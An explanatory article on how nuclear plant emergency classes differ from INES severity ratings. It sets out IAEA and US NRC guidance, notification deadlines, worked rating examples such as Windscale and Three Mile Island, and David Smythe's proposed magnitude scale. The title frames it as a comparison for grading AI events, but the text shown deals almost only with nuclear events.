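# Emergency classes and the INES severity scale: grading nuclear and AI events during and after they happen

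## Two grades for one nuclear event

A serious event at a nuclear power plant receives two grades. While the event is under way, the plant's operator uses current indicators to declare an emergency class, which can happen within minutes. The class triggers planned actions, such as evacuating the surrounding area. Separately, the country where the event occurred rates it on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), a seven-level scale that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) manages, to tell the public how significant the event is for safety. This rating may take weeks or months to settle. The two grades are easy to confuse because both run from minor to grave and can appear in the same press statement. Companies and governments have begun to write thresholds, reporting rules and harm scales for artificial intelligence (AI), and they face the same two tasks of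 acting in time and judging severity.

### What can go wrong at a reactor, and who acts

The fuel in a reactor core gives off heat as its atoms split. Shutting the reactor down stops the splitting, but the radioactive fragments left behind, called fission products, keep heating the fuel, so it needs cooling long afterwards. Cooling depends mostly on electric pumps. If the plant loses outside power, it uses diesel generators, then batteries. If cooling stops, the water around the fuel boils off and the fuel overheats and melts, which is called a core melt. When cooling fails across the core, most of the fuel is likely to melt, according to the IAEA's guide for national authorities, *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014). The batteries also power the instruments, so if they run out, operators can lose the readings they need to monitor the core while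 it is melting.

A core melt does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant. Most reactors in service have three barriers between the fission products and the environment: the fuel with its metal cladding, the cooling circuit, and the containment building. The IAEA's *Classification, Assessment and Prognosis During Nuclear Power Plant Emergencies* (2024) is based on the principle that once two or more barriers have failed, radioactive material may be able to escape, which is called a release.

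Engineers measure a release in becquerels. One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, which is very little (a human body contains several thousand becquerels of natural radioactivity), so accident reports use the terabecquerel, which is a trillion becquerels. For large releases, INES uses terabecquerels of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine and usually among the more significant substances to escape from a reactor. Becquerels do not measure harm. The dose, which is the radiation a person receives, also depends on the weather, the distance and whether that person got away in time.

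The operator acts first because it has the instruments. It declares the emergency class and alerts the off-site authorities. Under the IAEA's 2024 guidance, that first message will probably contain only the plant's name and location, the class, and the date and time of the declaration. Local and national authorities then decide on protective actions, such as evacuation or sheltering indoors. The national regulator, which licenses and inspects the plant, usually helps decide the INES rating later.

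The IAEA, an intergovernmental body in Vienna that is part of the United Nations system, writes safety standards and passes information between countries. Since the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, it has also shared its own forecasts of how an accident may develop. National authorities, not the IAEA, are responsible for ordering evacuations and assigning ratings.

### "What must be done now?" and "How serious was it?"

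An emergency class answers the first of these questions. The operator chooses a class by comparing what it can observe with a list of conditions drawn up beforehand (emergency action levels), each tied to a class, so it does not need to understand the accident first. The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists four classes in *Emergency Classification*: notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. The NRC groups events both by their potential or actual effects and by the response that results on and off the site, so a class partly describes the plant and partly prescribes what to do. The highest, general emergency, warrants prompt action to protect people outside the site. Each country sets up its own arrangements. The IAEA's international requirements for them date from 2015, and the agency proposed a revision in its *Document Preparation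 Profile (DPP)* (2025).

After the operator declares a general emergency, analysts still want to know when a release will begin, how long it will last and how large it will be. Their answers may widen the evacuation area, but the IAEA insists that the analysis must not delay the first protective actions, because evacuation takes time. Experts from several countries estimate that authorities need around ten hours to evacuate an area after receiving the recommendation, so an hour spent refining the analysis leaves them an hour less to do it.

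An INES rating grades the severity of an event after it has happened. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", with "Below scale/Level 0" for events of no safety significance. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in what is now Ukraine, is rated Level 7. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of the core melted but little radioactive material escaped, is rated Level 5. A rating takes account of harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers, and failures of defence in depth, the successive independent safety provisions that keep a single failure from causing harm. Under that last criterion, an event that hurt nobody can be rated as high as Level 3. Emergency classes and INES ratings therefore both cover actual and potential harm, but at different times and for different purposes.

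| | Emergency class | INES rating |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What must be done now? | How serious was it? |
| Who decides | The plant's operator, on the site | The country where the event occurred; often the operator proposes and the regulator agrees |
| When | During the event, as soon as a preset condition appears | When the evidence allows; provisional at first if need be, final ideally within six months |
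| From what evidence | Instrument readings, the state of equipment, visible events such as a fire | Estimates of the release and doses, damage to barriers, the safety provisions that failed |
| What follows | Actions planned in advance, up to evacuation | Information for the public, the press and other countries |
| How it is revised | The operator declares a different class as conditions change | The country replaces a provisional rating with a later one and explains the difference |
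| What an error costs | Too low: people are still there when the release comes. Too high: the harms of a needless evacuation | Confusion, rumour and a loss of trust in the authorities and the scale |

The consequences in the last row are very different. A class that is too low, or too late, can leave people in the path of a release. But a higher class isn't always safer, because evacuation also does harm. The IAEA mentions stress, road accidents and possible casualties among vulnerable people, and it advises against evacuating hospitals and nursing homes when a release is imminent and likely to be short.

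A wrong rating injures nobody directly, but it damages trust. In the 2014 guide, the IAEA warns that this happens both when a country raises a low provisional rating and when it lowers a high one. Frequent changes can make it look as if nobody understands the situation or has it under control. Losing trust presumably affects safety too, since the same officials may need people to follow their advice on sheltering.

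Who assigns the rating also affects trust. The operator may know the event best but be the least trusted party while it lasts. Some operators have also used INES ratings as performance indicators, which creates pressure to argue for a lower level. The IAEA leaves this choice to each country, but asks it to settle beforehand who rates events, who approves the ratings and who has the last word in a dispute. It also strongly recommends that other countries not offer their own opinions on the level.

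### How the IAEA separates them

The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), whose 2008 edition is still the usual reference for the method, states that INES "should not be confused with emergency classification systems" and that nobody should use it to determine emergency response. The rating should not be based on the extent of the response either. Emergency plans differ from one country to another, and authorities sometimes take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary given the size of the release. If ratings depended on evacuations, a cautious country would get a more severe rating than a careless one for the same accident.

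According to the IAEA's 2014 guide, emergency response protects people proactively, while countries rate events on INES retrospectively, once they know enough to judge the consequences. The IAEA also explains why even a quick and accurate rating would be a poor basis for an evacuation order. Officials who decide whether to move people have to consider the state of the plant, the weather, how many people live nearby and whether the roads can carry them. An INES rating reflects only some of these factors. The rating of a large release, for instance, doesn't account for wind direction or population density.

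The IAEA repeats the point on its websites. *The INES Scale* states that the scale "is not an emergency classification system". *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* adds that it is not a notification or reporting system for emergencies and should not trigger response actions. The agency probably repeats this so often because people keep making the mistake.

The two systems cover different sets of events. INES covers safety events in civil uses of radiation, and the IAEA excludes security-related events and malicious acts meant to expose people to radiation. Emergency classes apply whatever the cause, and the IAEA's 2024 guidance includes security events, along with fires and earthquakes, among the conditions that lead to one. An armed attack on a plant could therefore lead the operator to declare a general emergency but never receive an INES rating.

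### Where INES came from

This division of labour comes from the problem that INES was meant to solve. During the 1980s, several accidents at nuclear facilities drew worldwide press attention, and the public had no common way to tell a small event from a large one. Some countries already had national scales, and others proposed an international one modelled on earthquake scales. In 1990 the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) convened the experts who developed INES. They drew on experience with similar scales in France and Japan, according to the IAEA's manual, and one of their main concerns was to distinguish lesser accidents clearly from Chernobyl.

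The comparison with earthquakes is a good guide to what the designers intended. Seismologists publish a magnitude after an earthquake, and people find it useful, but they don't wait for it before leaving a building.

At first INES covered only nuclear power plants. The two agencies later extended it to other civil nuclear installations, then to the transport of radioactive material and to radiation sources in industry and hospitals, including lost sources that turn up in scrap metal. Use of the scale is voluntary, and each country decides whether, when and how to communicate an event. According to the IAEA, almost 80 countries have appointed an INES national officer, the expert who represents the country in the system and posts its ratings.

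### Retrospective does not mean slow

An INES rating grades an event after the fact, but it should not wait until the emergency response is finished. In the INES manual, the IAEA asks for prompt communication, because otherwise the press and the public will speculate and end up with a confused picture of the event. The IAEA strongly encourages countries to tell the others about any event at Level 2 or above, or one that attracts international interest, within 24 hours if possible. If the facts are incomplete, the country should issue a provisional rating and follow it with a final one.

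Guidance differs on what a provisional rating should capture. According to the 2009 manual, when a large release is possible but has not happened, the provisional level will probably reflect only what has occurred so far. In the 2014 guide, the IAEA asked for the best possible judgement of what the final outcome will be. The first approach makes later increases likely in an accident that is getting worse. The second should lead to fewer revisions, but it adds a forecast to a scale that is meant to be retrospective. Even then, the forecast is about how serious the event will prove to be, not whether a mayor should order an evacuation.

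Officials can announce an upper or lower limit before they know an event's exact rating. An early statement that the rating will be no higher than Level 2 can stop rumours about a minor event. In a severe accident, officials can say that the event is "at least" a certain level, which the IAEA recommends when a single number would be a guess. The IAEA also warns against publishing a rating that contradicts the rest of the message, such as a low number alongside an announcement of a major event. If no rating is ready, officials should release information about the event without one.

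The guide includes model answers for officials who face the press in the first hours of a severe accident. One is for the question of why the accident has no INES rating yet. The official replies that the site has declared a site emergency or general emergency, that work to stabilise the plant and protect the public is in progress, and that a further report will follow in a few hours, "possibly including an INES rating".

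## How an emergency class is declared

An official can announce an emergency class hours before anyone assigns an INES rating because most of the decisions were made before the accident. The operator already has its emergency action levels, and every emergency organisation has a plan for each class. When an indicator crosses one of those levels, the operator declares the class and notifies the authorities outside the site, and the planned actions begin.

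The IAEA's 2024 guidance explains how to use an indicator to determine the emergency class. It is expert opinion rather than a consensus of the agency's member countries. It does not cover notification, so the notification deadlines below come from US rules.

### From an indicator to a class

An emergency action level must be clear enough for the operator to recognise quickly and easily. Most are symptom-based, meaning they depend on a measurement such as temperature, water level or radioactivity. For example, in a pressurised-water reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, the IAEA takes a temperature of 700°C at the exit of the reactor core as the point at which the metal tubes around the fuel start to burst. At that reading the plant has lost a barrier, and the operator must declare at least a facility emergency, the second of the IAEA's four classes.

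Other action levels are event-based. If toxic fumes or intruders force the staff to leave the control room, the operator declares an alert, the lowest IAEA class. If the staff then cannot reach or operate the backup control room, the operator raises the class to facility emergency.

Symptom-based levels presumably work better for accidents that nobody foresaw, since a core overheats in much the same way whatever stopped the cooling. But instrument readings can be misleading. Plants store used fuel in pools of water, and the reading on a radiation monitor beside the pool rises as the water level drops. A fault in the monitor or nearby contamination can also raise the reading. The IAEA therefore wants a second sign of water loss, such as a report from a worker, before the operator relies on the monitor.

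The IAEA sorts its action levels into four categories. The operator checks every category that applies and declares the highest class that results.

- Radiation and dose: The operator declares a general emergency if people off the site have received, or are projected to receive, a dose above the national criterion for urgent protective action. The IAEA suggests 100 millisieverts in the first seven days (natural sources give most people a few millisieverts a year). A tenth of the criterion is enough for a site area emergency.
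- Barriers: Losing any one barrier requires at least an alert. If it is the fuel or the cooling circuit, the class is facility emergency. Losing any two barriers requires a site area emergency, and losing both the fuel and the cooling circuit requires a general emergency, even if the containment building is intact.
- Fires, natural events and security events: For an armed attack, the class depends largely on how far the attackers get. Hostile action inside the plant's outer security area requires an alert. If it reaches the equipment whose sabotage could cause a serious release, the operator declares a general emergency.
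- Safety systems and equipment: This category covers losses of power, cooling, alarms and the means of shutting the reactor down.

Declaring a class sometimes takes judgement. In the category for fires, natural events and security events, the IAEA lets the person in charge declare any class for an unlisted condition that they judge to warrant the same actions as a listed one. The regulator may also assess the declared class independently and ask the operator to explain it.

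In the United States, the operator of a new plant must agree on its initial action levels with state and local governments and get the NRC's approval. The same governments then review the levels every year, so the people who would have to order an evacuation have already seen the conditions that would lead to one. Many of the levels come from NEI 99-01, a generic scheme written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and endorsed by the NRC.

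### The classes and what they set in motion

The IAEA and the US each use four classes, three of which have the same names. Alert is the lowest class in the IAEA system but the second lowest in the US system, which has notification of unusual event below it. The IAEA's other class is facility emergency, which ranks above alert and covers events that endanger people on the site but nobody outside it.

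The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2022) explains in plain terms what residents should expect under the US classes. The network's *Emergency Action Level* describes how the staff response grows with the severity of the class.

| IAEA class | What it sets in motion | US class | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | | Notification of unusual event | Plant staff and outside agencies pay closer attention; the public does nothing |
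| Alert | Staff assess the event and limit its consequences; on-site responders get ready | Alert | Staff go to the emergency facilities as a precaution; the public will probably do nothing |
| Facility emergency | Staff protect people on the site; there is no hazard outside it | (none) | |
| Site area emergency | Staff protect people on the site; outside authorities prepare to act; teams measure radiation off the site | Site area emergency | Officials sound sirens and give instructions if the public needs to act |
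| General emergency | Authorities promptly protect people on and off the site | General emergency | The operator normally recommends protective actions, and officials decide on them |

US planners prepare for protective actions within about 10 miles (16 km) of a large plant, an area called the plume exposure zone. These actions include evacuation, sheltering and possibly handing out potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine, according to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*. Within about 50 miles, federal and state governments may test food and water and remove anything unsafe. State officials can extend particular actions beyond either zone.

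The NRC states in *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* that it does not require plants to use INES when classifying events or notifying outside authorities.

### The US deadlines

The main US deadlines are in *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations. As of late August 2026, it still required operators to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes. The 15 minutes start when the control room has indications that the plant has exceeded an action level, whether or not anyone has understood them yet. The operator must declare the emergency as soon as it has identified the class, even if time remains.

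Operators may not treat this period as a grace period for repairs. If a plant exceeds an action level at 2:00 pm, the crew has to declare an emergency even if it thinks it can fix the fault by 2:10. Without this rule, crews would have a reason to try one more repair first, and outside authorities would hear late about the emergencies in which the repairs failed. The crew may take other safety actions first if the public needs them, but only if the delay doesn't prevent state and local authorities from protecting people.

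After declaring an emergency class, the operator must be able to notify state and local agencies within another 15 minutes. It must then notify the NRC immediately, and no later than one hour after the declaration, under *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (section 50.72 of the Code of Federal Regulations). For an alert or any higher class, it must also start sending plant readings to the NRC over a data link within an hour.

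State and local officials, rather than the operator, decide whether to alert the public. Their sirens and other warning systems should be able to reach essentially everyone in the 10-mile zone within about 15 minutes. If the plant exceeds an action level at 2:00 pm and everyone takes the full time allowed, the operator declares at 2:15, the state knows by 2:30 and residents hear the warning by about 2:45, assuming officials decide at once. The NRC might not hear until 3:15. Notifying the state first makes sense because the NRC doesn't evacuate anyone. In most events, officials would have more time to decide whether to sound the sirens.

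These deadlines may change. The NRC plans to consider whether the 15-minute notification practice is still appropriate, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*, a summary of a 2025 notice. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed letting all reactor types use performance-based emergency planning, in which a plant shows that its arrangements work instead of following a prescribed design. The agency's chairman said the commission might review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported.

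### A loss of power, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a storm disconnects a pressurised-water reactor from the grid while it is running at full power. The reactor shuts down, and only one of the plant's emergency diesel generators starts. The plant still has power, but one more failure would leave it with none. If the plant stays in this state for 15 minutes, the operator declares an alert under the IAEA's 2024 scheme.

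That 15-minute wait is part of the action level and screens out momentary faults. If a second generator starts after 12 minutes, the plant never reached the action level and the operator doesn't need to declare anything. The 15 minutes in the US rule is a separate period that begins once a plant has exceeded an action level.

Now the last generator fails, and the plant loses all its alternating current, which engineers call a station blackout. The IAEA's scheme requires an alert straight away, so the class stays at alert. That class is still appropriate because the batteries run the instruments, the barriers are intact, and the IAEA notes that a blackout does not cause a significant release unless it leads to a leak from the cooling circuit.

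Without recovery, the class rises with the state of the reactor:

1. The cooling water heats up past its boiling point at the pressure in the circuit. It now carries heat away from the fuel less well, and the operator declares a facility emergency. (This step doesn't apply to boiling-water reactors.) Losing all battery power for 15 minutes also requires a facility emergency, because the crew can no longer monitor and control the plant properly.
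2. The cooling circuit starts to lose water. Rising pressure may force the relief valves open, or the crew may open them deliberately under its emergency procedures. The seals on the main pumps may also fail once their own supply of cooling water stops. The plant now has a blackout and a broken barrier, and the operator declares a site area emergency.
3. The crew cannot replace the lost water, so the level falls towards the top of the fuel and the temperature climbs rapidly. The operator declares a general emergency when damage to the fuel has begun, is imminent or is anticipated.

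At this third step, the containment building may still be intact, and radioactive material may not have escaped. The IAEA does not require the operator to wait for the containment to fail before declaring a general emergency, because the declaration should come early enough for people to act before a significant release.

The IAEA gives no times for the three steps, because the pace depends on factors such as the pressure in the circuit and the size and position of the leak. It does give rough times for what happens once water no longer covers the core. After more than 15 minutes, the fuel tubes fail and release the radioactive gases inside them. After more than 30 minutes, 10–50% of the core has melted. After more than an hour, the whole core may have melted, and it may breach the reactor vessel and the containment even if the crew covers it with water again.

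### Declaring before a release

Under the IAEA's scheme, an action level counts as reached when the operator expects the plant to reach it. The agency calls this forecasting "prognosis" and uses "assessment" for judging the plant's present state. In the blackout example, suppose the batteries will last four hours and the crew learns that nobody can restore power for ten. If the crew concludes that the fuel will overheat before power returns, it can declare a general emergency while water still covers the core.

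To make such a forecast, analysts list the equipment that still works and assess whether it will keep working. If a single pump is keeping up with a leak, for example, they check how long its water tank will last and whether the motor's bearing is getting hotter. They also consider whether the reactor would lose its cooling if the pump stopped, and whether a barrier would then fail. The IAEA doesn't set a fixed time horizon for the forecast. When several failures are possible, analysts should plan around the one that would threaten the public soonest. They may count repaired or mobile equipment only after confirmation that it is connected and working.

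If a release looks likely, analysts then estimate when it will start, how long it will last and how large it will be. They check whether it will start within about ten hours, roughly the time an evacuation needs, although countries may choose another figure. A release expected sooner may begin before authorities can finish evacuating the zone nearest the plant. The IAEA suggests separating releases shorter than eight hours from longer ones, because people might safely stay indoors through a release that starts at nightfall and ends before daybreak. When estimating size, analysts mainly need to know whether the release will be dangerous beyond the nearest zone, in which case authorities may have to act over a wider area.

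The first protective actions cannot wait for these estimates, because an uncovered core can melt completely in little more than an hour. If the operator waits until the fuel is uncovered, residents may have to rely on the containment to hold for most of the evacuation.

### The cost of being wrong

Bad weather or darkness makes an evacuation more harmful. The IAEA thinks evacuation may not be justified when a short release is about to begin, particularly if the weather, roads or communications are bad. Sheltering may be safer. According to PolicyRisk, the NRC is also weighing the harms of protective actions against those of radiation, and may develop tools to help officials do so during an emergency.

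A simple calculation shows why a good system will still produce alarms that prove unneeded. Let *p* be the probability that a dangerous release follows, *M* the net harm that early action prevents if it does, and *F* the harm that the same action causes if it does not. Acting early is better on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed release is nine times as harmful as a needless evacuation, authorities should evacuate whenever the probability of a release is above 10%. Near that threshold, about nine in ten evacuations would turn out to be unnecessary, but each would still have been the right decision. The ratio of nine is illustrative. The IAEA gives no such figure, and deaths from an evacuation are hard to compare with cancers decades later. But as long as a missed release is much worse than a needless evacuation, the right threshold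 is well below 50%.

Declaring too early is also easier to correct than declaring too late. The operator can explain the error and officials can call people back, although some will already have come to harm. After a late declaration, the hours in which people might have left have already passed.

The classes also limit the harm from most false alarms. Some staff may lose a night's sleep over an unneeded alert, but the public does not have to act. Only a general emergency normally leads to large-scale action outside the site, and even then the authorities choose between evacuation and sheltering. The case for declaring readily is therefore very strong for the lower classes and weaker for the highest, where the harm of a needless evacuation is a serious objection. The best answer is probably to improve the choice of protective action, as the NRC's proposed tools might, rather than to delay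 the declaration, because a late declaration removes that choice.

### Lowering or ending a class

The IAEA's guidance covers raising a class in detail but has no matching procedure for lowering one. In principle, the same action levels apply. Once the crew has restored power and confirmed that the equipment works, analysts can include that equipment in their forecast, and a higher class based only on expected damage may no longer be necessary. If the fuel has already melted, however, restoring power does not restore the barrier, so the condition for a general emergency still holds.

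The US Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to tell the NRC immediately when it changes or ends the emergency class. The notification rule sets no condition that the plant must meet before either step. During the event, the operator must also report whether its protective measures are working and any plant behaviour it does not understand.

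## How an INES rating is worked out

After the operator ends the emergency class, the country still has to decide the event's final severity rating. It may already have issued a provisional rating, which is worked out the same way. Officials assess the event on three criteria: harm to people and the environment, damage to radiological barriers and controls, and loss of defence in depth. They assign a level for each criterion, and the highest of the three becomes the event's rating. The IAEA then asks officials to check this rating against the general description of that level.

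The table gives the main conditions for each level. Releases are in terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131, or the equivalent amount of other substances.

| Level | People and the environment | Barriers and controls | Defence in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: Major accident | Release above about 50,000 TBq | | |
| 6: Serious accident | Release of about 5,000–50,000 TBq | | |
| 5: Accident with wider consequences | Release of about 500–5,000 TBq, or several deaths from radiation | More than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts | |
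| 4: Accident with local consequences | Release of tens to about 500 TBq, or one death from radiation | More than about 0.1% of the core's radioactive material escapes from the fuel | |
| 3: Serious incident | A radiation injury that does not kill, such as a burn | More than 1,000 millisieverts an hour in a working area | A near accident with no safety provisions left |
| 2: Incident | More than 10 millisieverts to a member of the public | More than 50 millisieverts an hour in a working area | Serious failures of safety provisions, though others still work |
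| 1: Anomaly | | | Minor failures, or a dose above a legal annual limit |

The empty cells at the top right are deliberate. Failed safety provisions alone cannot take an event above Level 3, and damage inside a plant cannot take it above Level 5 if little radioactive material escapes. For a reactor, Levels 6 and 7 therefore depend on the size of the release. (The manual also has a route to Level 6 for a few tens of radiation deaths, but the IAEA's 2014 guide says that only the release counts at these two levels.)

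### Near misses and melted fuel

Most events at nuclear sites harm nobody, and without the defence-in-depth criterion nearly all of them would be rated Level 0. For facilities other than operating reactors, officials first ask how bad the event would have been if every safety provision had failed. They then count the independent provisions that still worked. The event can be rated up to Level 3 if the worst outcome would have been Level 5 or higher, and up to Level 2 if it would have been Level 4.

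In one of the IAEA's worked examples, staff moved a container of highly radioactive waste into a shielded cell while the cell's doors were open. The interlocks that should have prevented this had all failed. Anyone inside could have received a fatal dose, which would have been Level 4. The only remaining protection was a permit system that required people entering the cell to wear a radiation alarm. Staff quickly closed the doors and nobody received any extra radiation, but the event was still rated Level 2. In another example, a plant's normal and emergency ventilation both failed. The worst outcome could again have been Level 4, but the firefighting system and the building itself still gave protection, so the event was rated Level 1.

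For a reactor running at power, officials consider whether the event required the safety systems to operate, how far those systems had deteriorated, and how likely a fault requiring them was. At any facility, they can add one level if a single cause disabled several systems, or if procedures or safety culture were poor, but they can't exceed the limit. The IAEA lists the 2006 event at Forsmark in Sweden at Level 2, partly because of a common-cause failure in the plant's emergency power supply.

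The criterion for barriers and controls applies only to large facilities. It exists because a core melt inside an intact containment building would otherwise be rated Level 3, as a near miss. At Three Mile Island, more than 10% of the fuel melted, but nobody off the site could have received more than about 0.8 millisieverts. The release was far too small for Level 4, so the accident is rated Level 5 solely because of the melted fuel.

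Nobody can see how much of a damaged core has melted, so the IAEA suggests that operators and regulators agree beforehand on symptoms of fuel damage, such as the radioactivity of the cooling water. These symptoms resemble emergency action levels, but their purpose is to speed up the rating. According to the IAEA's 2014 guide, if cooling has failed across the core, Level 5 is more likely to be right than Level 4.

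### Adding up a release

A damaged reactor releases a mixture of isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass), and a terabecquerel of one may be far more dangerous than a terabecquerel of another. Officials therefore convert each isotope into the amount of iodine-131 that would give the same dose. The IAEA calls this radiological equivalence. The sum is

*R* = (*A*₁ × *f*₁) + (*A*₂ × *f*₂) + …

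where *A* is the activity of each isotope released to the air, in terabecquerels, and *f* is its factor. Iodine-131 has a factor of 1, caesium-137 has 40, strontium-90 has 20 and plutonium-239 has 10,000. Noble gases such as xenon count as zero, because they disperse without settling on the ground or staying in the body.

The IAEA calculates these factors by adding the dose an adult would get from breathing the material as it passes to the dose from material on the ground over the next 50 years. For equal releases, caesium-137 gives about 40 times the dose of iodine-131. About 94% of the caesium dose comes from the ground, compared with about half of the iodine dose. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, while caesium-137 takes about 30 years.

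The calculation leaves out radiation doses from food because the IAEA assumes that authorities will stop people from eating anything dangerously contaminated. The calculation therefore relies on one part of the emergency response working, even though a rating is supposed to ignore the response.

Early estimates of a release are rough, so the IAEA defines the levels in loose terms such as "hundreds to thousands" of terabecquerels (TBq). To help countries apply them consistently, it suggests approximate boundaries of 500 TBq between Levels 4 and 5, 5,000 TBq between Levels 5 and 6, and 50,000 TBq between Levels 6 and 7.

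One worked example is a fire in an air-cooled reactor that made plutonium. It closely resembles the 1957 fire at Windscale in England. Operators were heating the reactor's graphite to release energy that had built up in it, but too much came out at once. The fuel overheated, and the uranium and graphite caught fire. Analysts estimated that 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137 escaped. The range is therefore:

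- Low estimate: 500 + (20 × 40) = 1,300 TBq
- High estimate: 700 + (40 × 40) = 2,300 TBq

Both totals are between 500 and 5,000, so the fire is Level 5. Caesium makes up about 5% of the activity but more than 60% of the total after conversion. The rating is fairly robust, since the high estimate would have to more than double to reach Level 6.

Windscale and Three Mile Island are both rated Level 5, but for different reasons. At Windscale a large amount of radioactive material escaped, while at Three Mile Island the fuel melted but the containment held. Because the rating is the highest of three results, a resident who hears "Level 5" cannot tell which kind of accident it was, so officials need to give the reason along with the rating.

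A large release is hard to measure directly, so analysts estimate it with models based on either the condition of the plant or samples collected outside. The IAEA warns that these models often contain cautious assumptions, which could make a rating too high if nobody checks them against the actual accident.

### Why the release counts and the evacuation does not

Rating an accident only by the radiation that people received can understate its severity. In an IAEA example, about half the fuel rods at a power station fail, but the police immediately evacuate everyone within two kilometres and nobody receives more than 1 millisievert. Judged by doses alone, this accident would be Level 0.

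The plant has released about 2 TBq of iodine-131 and 1 TBq of caesium-137, together equivalent to 42 TBq of iodine-131. That is close to the release expected at Level 4. About 0.5% of the core's radioactive material has also escaped from the fuel, which is enough for Level 4 under the criterion for barriers and controls. The accident is therefore rated Level 4. A rating based on doses would have made a serious failure at the plant look trivial, because the quick police response kept doses low. The evacuation itself does not raise the rating.

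The problem is worse for larger accidents. If people leave in time, their doses do not rise in proportion to the release, so a rating based on doses would understate the accident's severity. It would also leave out land too contaminated to live on.

For smaller events, however, officials use the doses people received, taking protective actions into account, and the number of people exposed. If 15 members of the public each receive 20 millisieverts, the dose gives Level 2 and the number of people raises it to Level 3. The rules are stricter for injuries and deaths. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, people broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source and four died. One death would have made the event Level 4, and four made it Level 5, even though the release was well below the Level 4 threshold.

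Rating small events by dose makes sense because the dose is most of the harm. The drawback is that a quick rescue can lower a small event's rating, even though evacuating people quickly does not lower the rating of a large release.

### From first report to final rating

When an operator proposes a rating, the IAEA considers it good practice for staff who do not run the plant to work it out, and for the regulator to agree to every rating, even Levels 0 and 1. For events involving radiation sources, where there are many small operators, the regulator does the rating itself.

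The country's INES national officer usually carries out at least the final review, and defines how the country resolves disagreements about ratings. Some countries have more than one officer, because an expert on reactors may know little about hospital equipment.

The officer then posts an event rating form on the IAEA's information system, within the 24-hour target if possible, and the system passes it to other countries. The form also explains how the country reached the rating. Under the IAEA's manual, other national officers see this explanation but the public does not.

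A country may revise a provisional rating more than once, as Japan did after Fukushima. The IAEA recommends that a country issue a final rating only once it is confident the rating will not change. That will probably be after the emergency response has ended.

### No level above 7

Level 7 starts at about 50,000 TBq and has no upper limit. In the IAEA's worked example based on Chernobyl, the release was equivalent to 5.4 million TBq, more than 100 times the threshold, so a release a hundredth as large would also be rated Level 7. If the scale continued above Level 7, with each level starting at ten times the one below, Chernobyl would be Level 9.

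When officials have to explain why Level 7 accidents can have such different consequences, the IAEA advises them to say that the threshold is well below the release in either of the two Level 7 accidents so far, and that the rating does not reflect wind, population or the success of protective actions. That answer explains why two equal releases can do different amounts of harm, but not why two very unequal releases should share a level.

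A better defence of stopping at Level 7 is that INES is for communicating with the public, and the public probably doesn't need a higher number to understand that a Level 7 accident is extremely serious. But without higher levels, it is harder to compare accidents afterwards. Officials could largely make up for this by publishing the estimated release next to the rating.

More levels might also confuse people, because INES is logarithmic, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Such scales are not easy for the public to interpret, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The RAIN scale* (2025), a comment on a newer scale for explaining radiation. The IAEA advises officials to mention that an event is, for example, Level 3 on a seven-level scale. Someone who doesn't know the scale is logarithmic could easily think this event was nearly half as bad as Chernobyl, which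 was Level 7 and is meant to be about 10,000 times as severe.

### A magnitude scale for nuclear accidents

In *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, the geophysicist David Smythe (2011) proposed replacing INES with a scale with no upper limit. He objected that INES is a set of steps with nothing defined beyond Level 7, that it was designed for public relations, and that it confuses magnitude with intensity. Seismologists distinguish magnitude, the size of an earthquake at its source, from intensity, its effects at a particular place. INES rates some events by their radioactive releases and others by doses or deaths.

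Smythe's Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale uses only the release to the atmosphere:

*M* = log₁₀(20 × *R*)

Here *R* is again the release in terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131 equivalent. Each increase of one in magnitude means ten times as much radioactive material. Chernobyl's release of 5.4 million TBq gives a magnitude of 8.0.

The factor of 20 aligns the scale with INES. Releases of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 TBq have magnitudes of exactly 4, 5 and 6, so an accident that is Level 5 because of its release should have a magnitude between 4 and 5. Smythe (2011), in *Appendix*, gives the Windscale fire a magnitude of 4.6, which is in the middle of that range. The two scales therefore agree, although Smythe cites the magnitude as lower than the accident's INES level of 5.

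Other cases support him better. He calculates that the 1993 accident at Seversk in Russia, rated Level 4, released about 3,500 TBq, which would be Level 5. That figure depends on an assumption about how much of the release was plutonium. The 2003 accident at Paks in Hungary was rated Level 3, but his magnitude of 3.9 implies a release of about 400 TBq, which would be Level 4.

In *Nuclear accidents*, a summary for general readers, Smythe finds that four of the 33 accidents for which he had good figures had a far higher magnitude than the rest: Chernobyl (8.0), Three Mile Island (7.9), Fukushima (7.5) and Kyshtym, a 1957 explosion at a Soviet waste tank (7.3). The next largest was 5.2. He suggests that accidents run out of control once they pass a certain point, and expects a catastrophic one every 12 to 15 years. Since INES has only two Level 7 accidents in about 60 years, he concludes that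 it understates the frequency of catastrophic accidents by at least half.

Two of these four magnitudes are doubtful. For Three Mile Island, Smythe rejects the official release figure of 370,000 TBq as too low and uses 3.7 million. He says even the official figure would give a magnitude of 6.9. But most of that release was noble gas, which counts as zero in the iodine-131 equivalent his formula requires. He also relies on studies of cancer near the plant, which he acknowledges are controversial.

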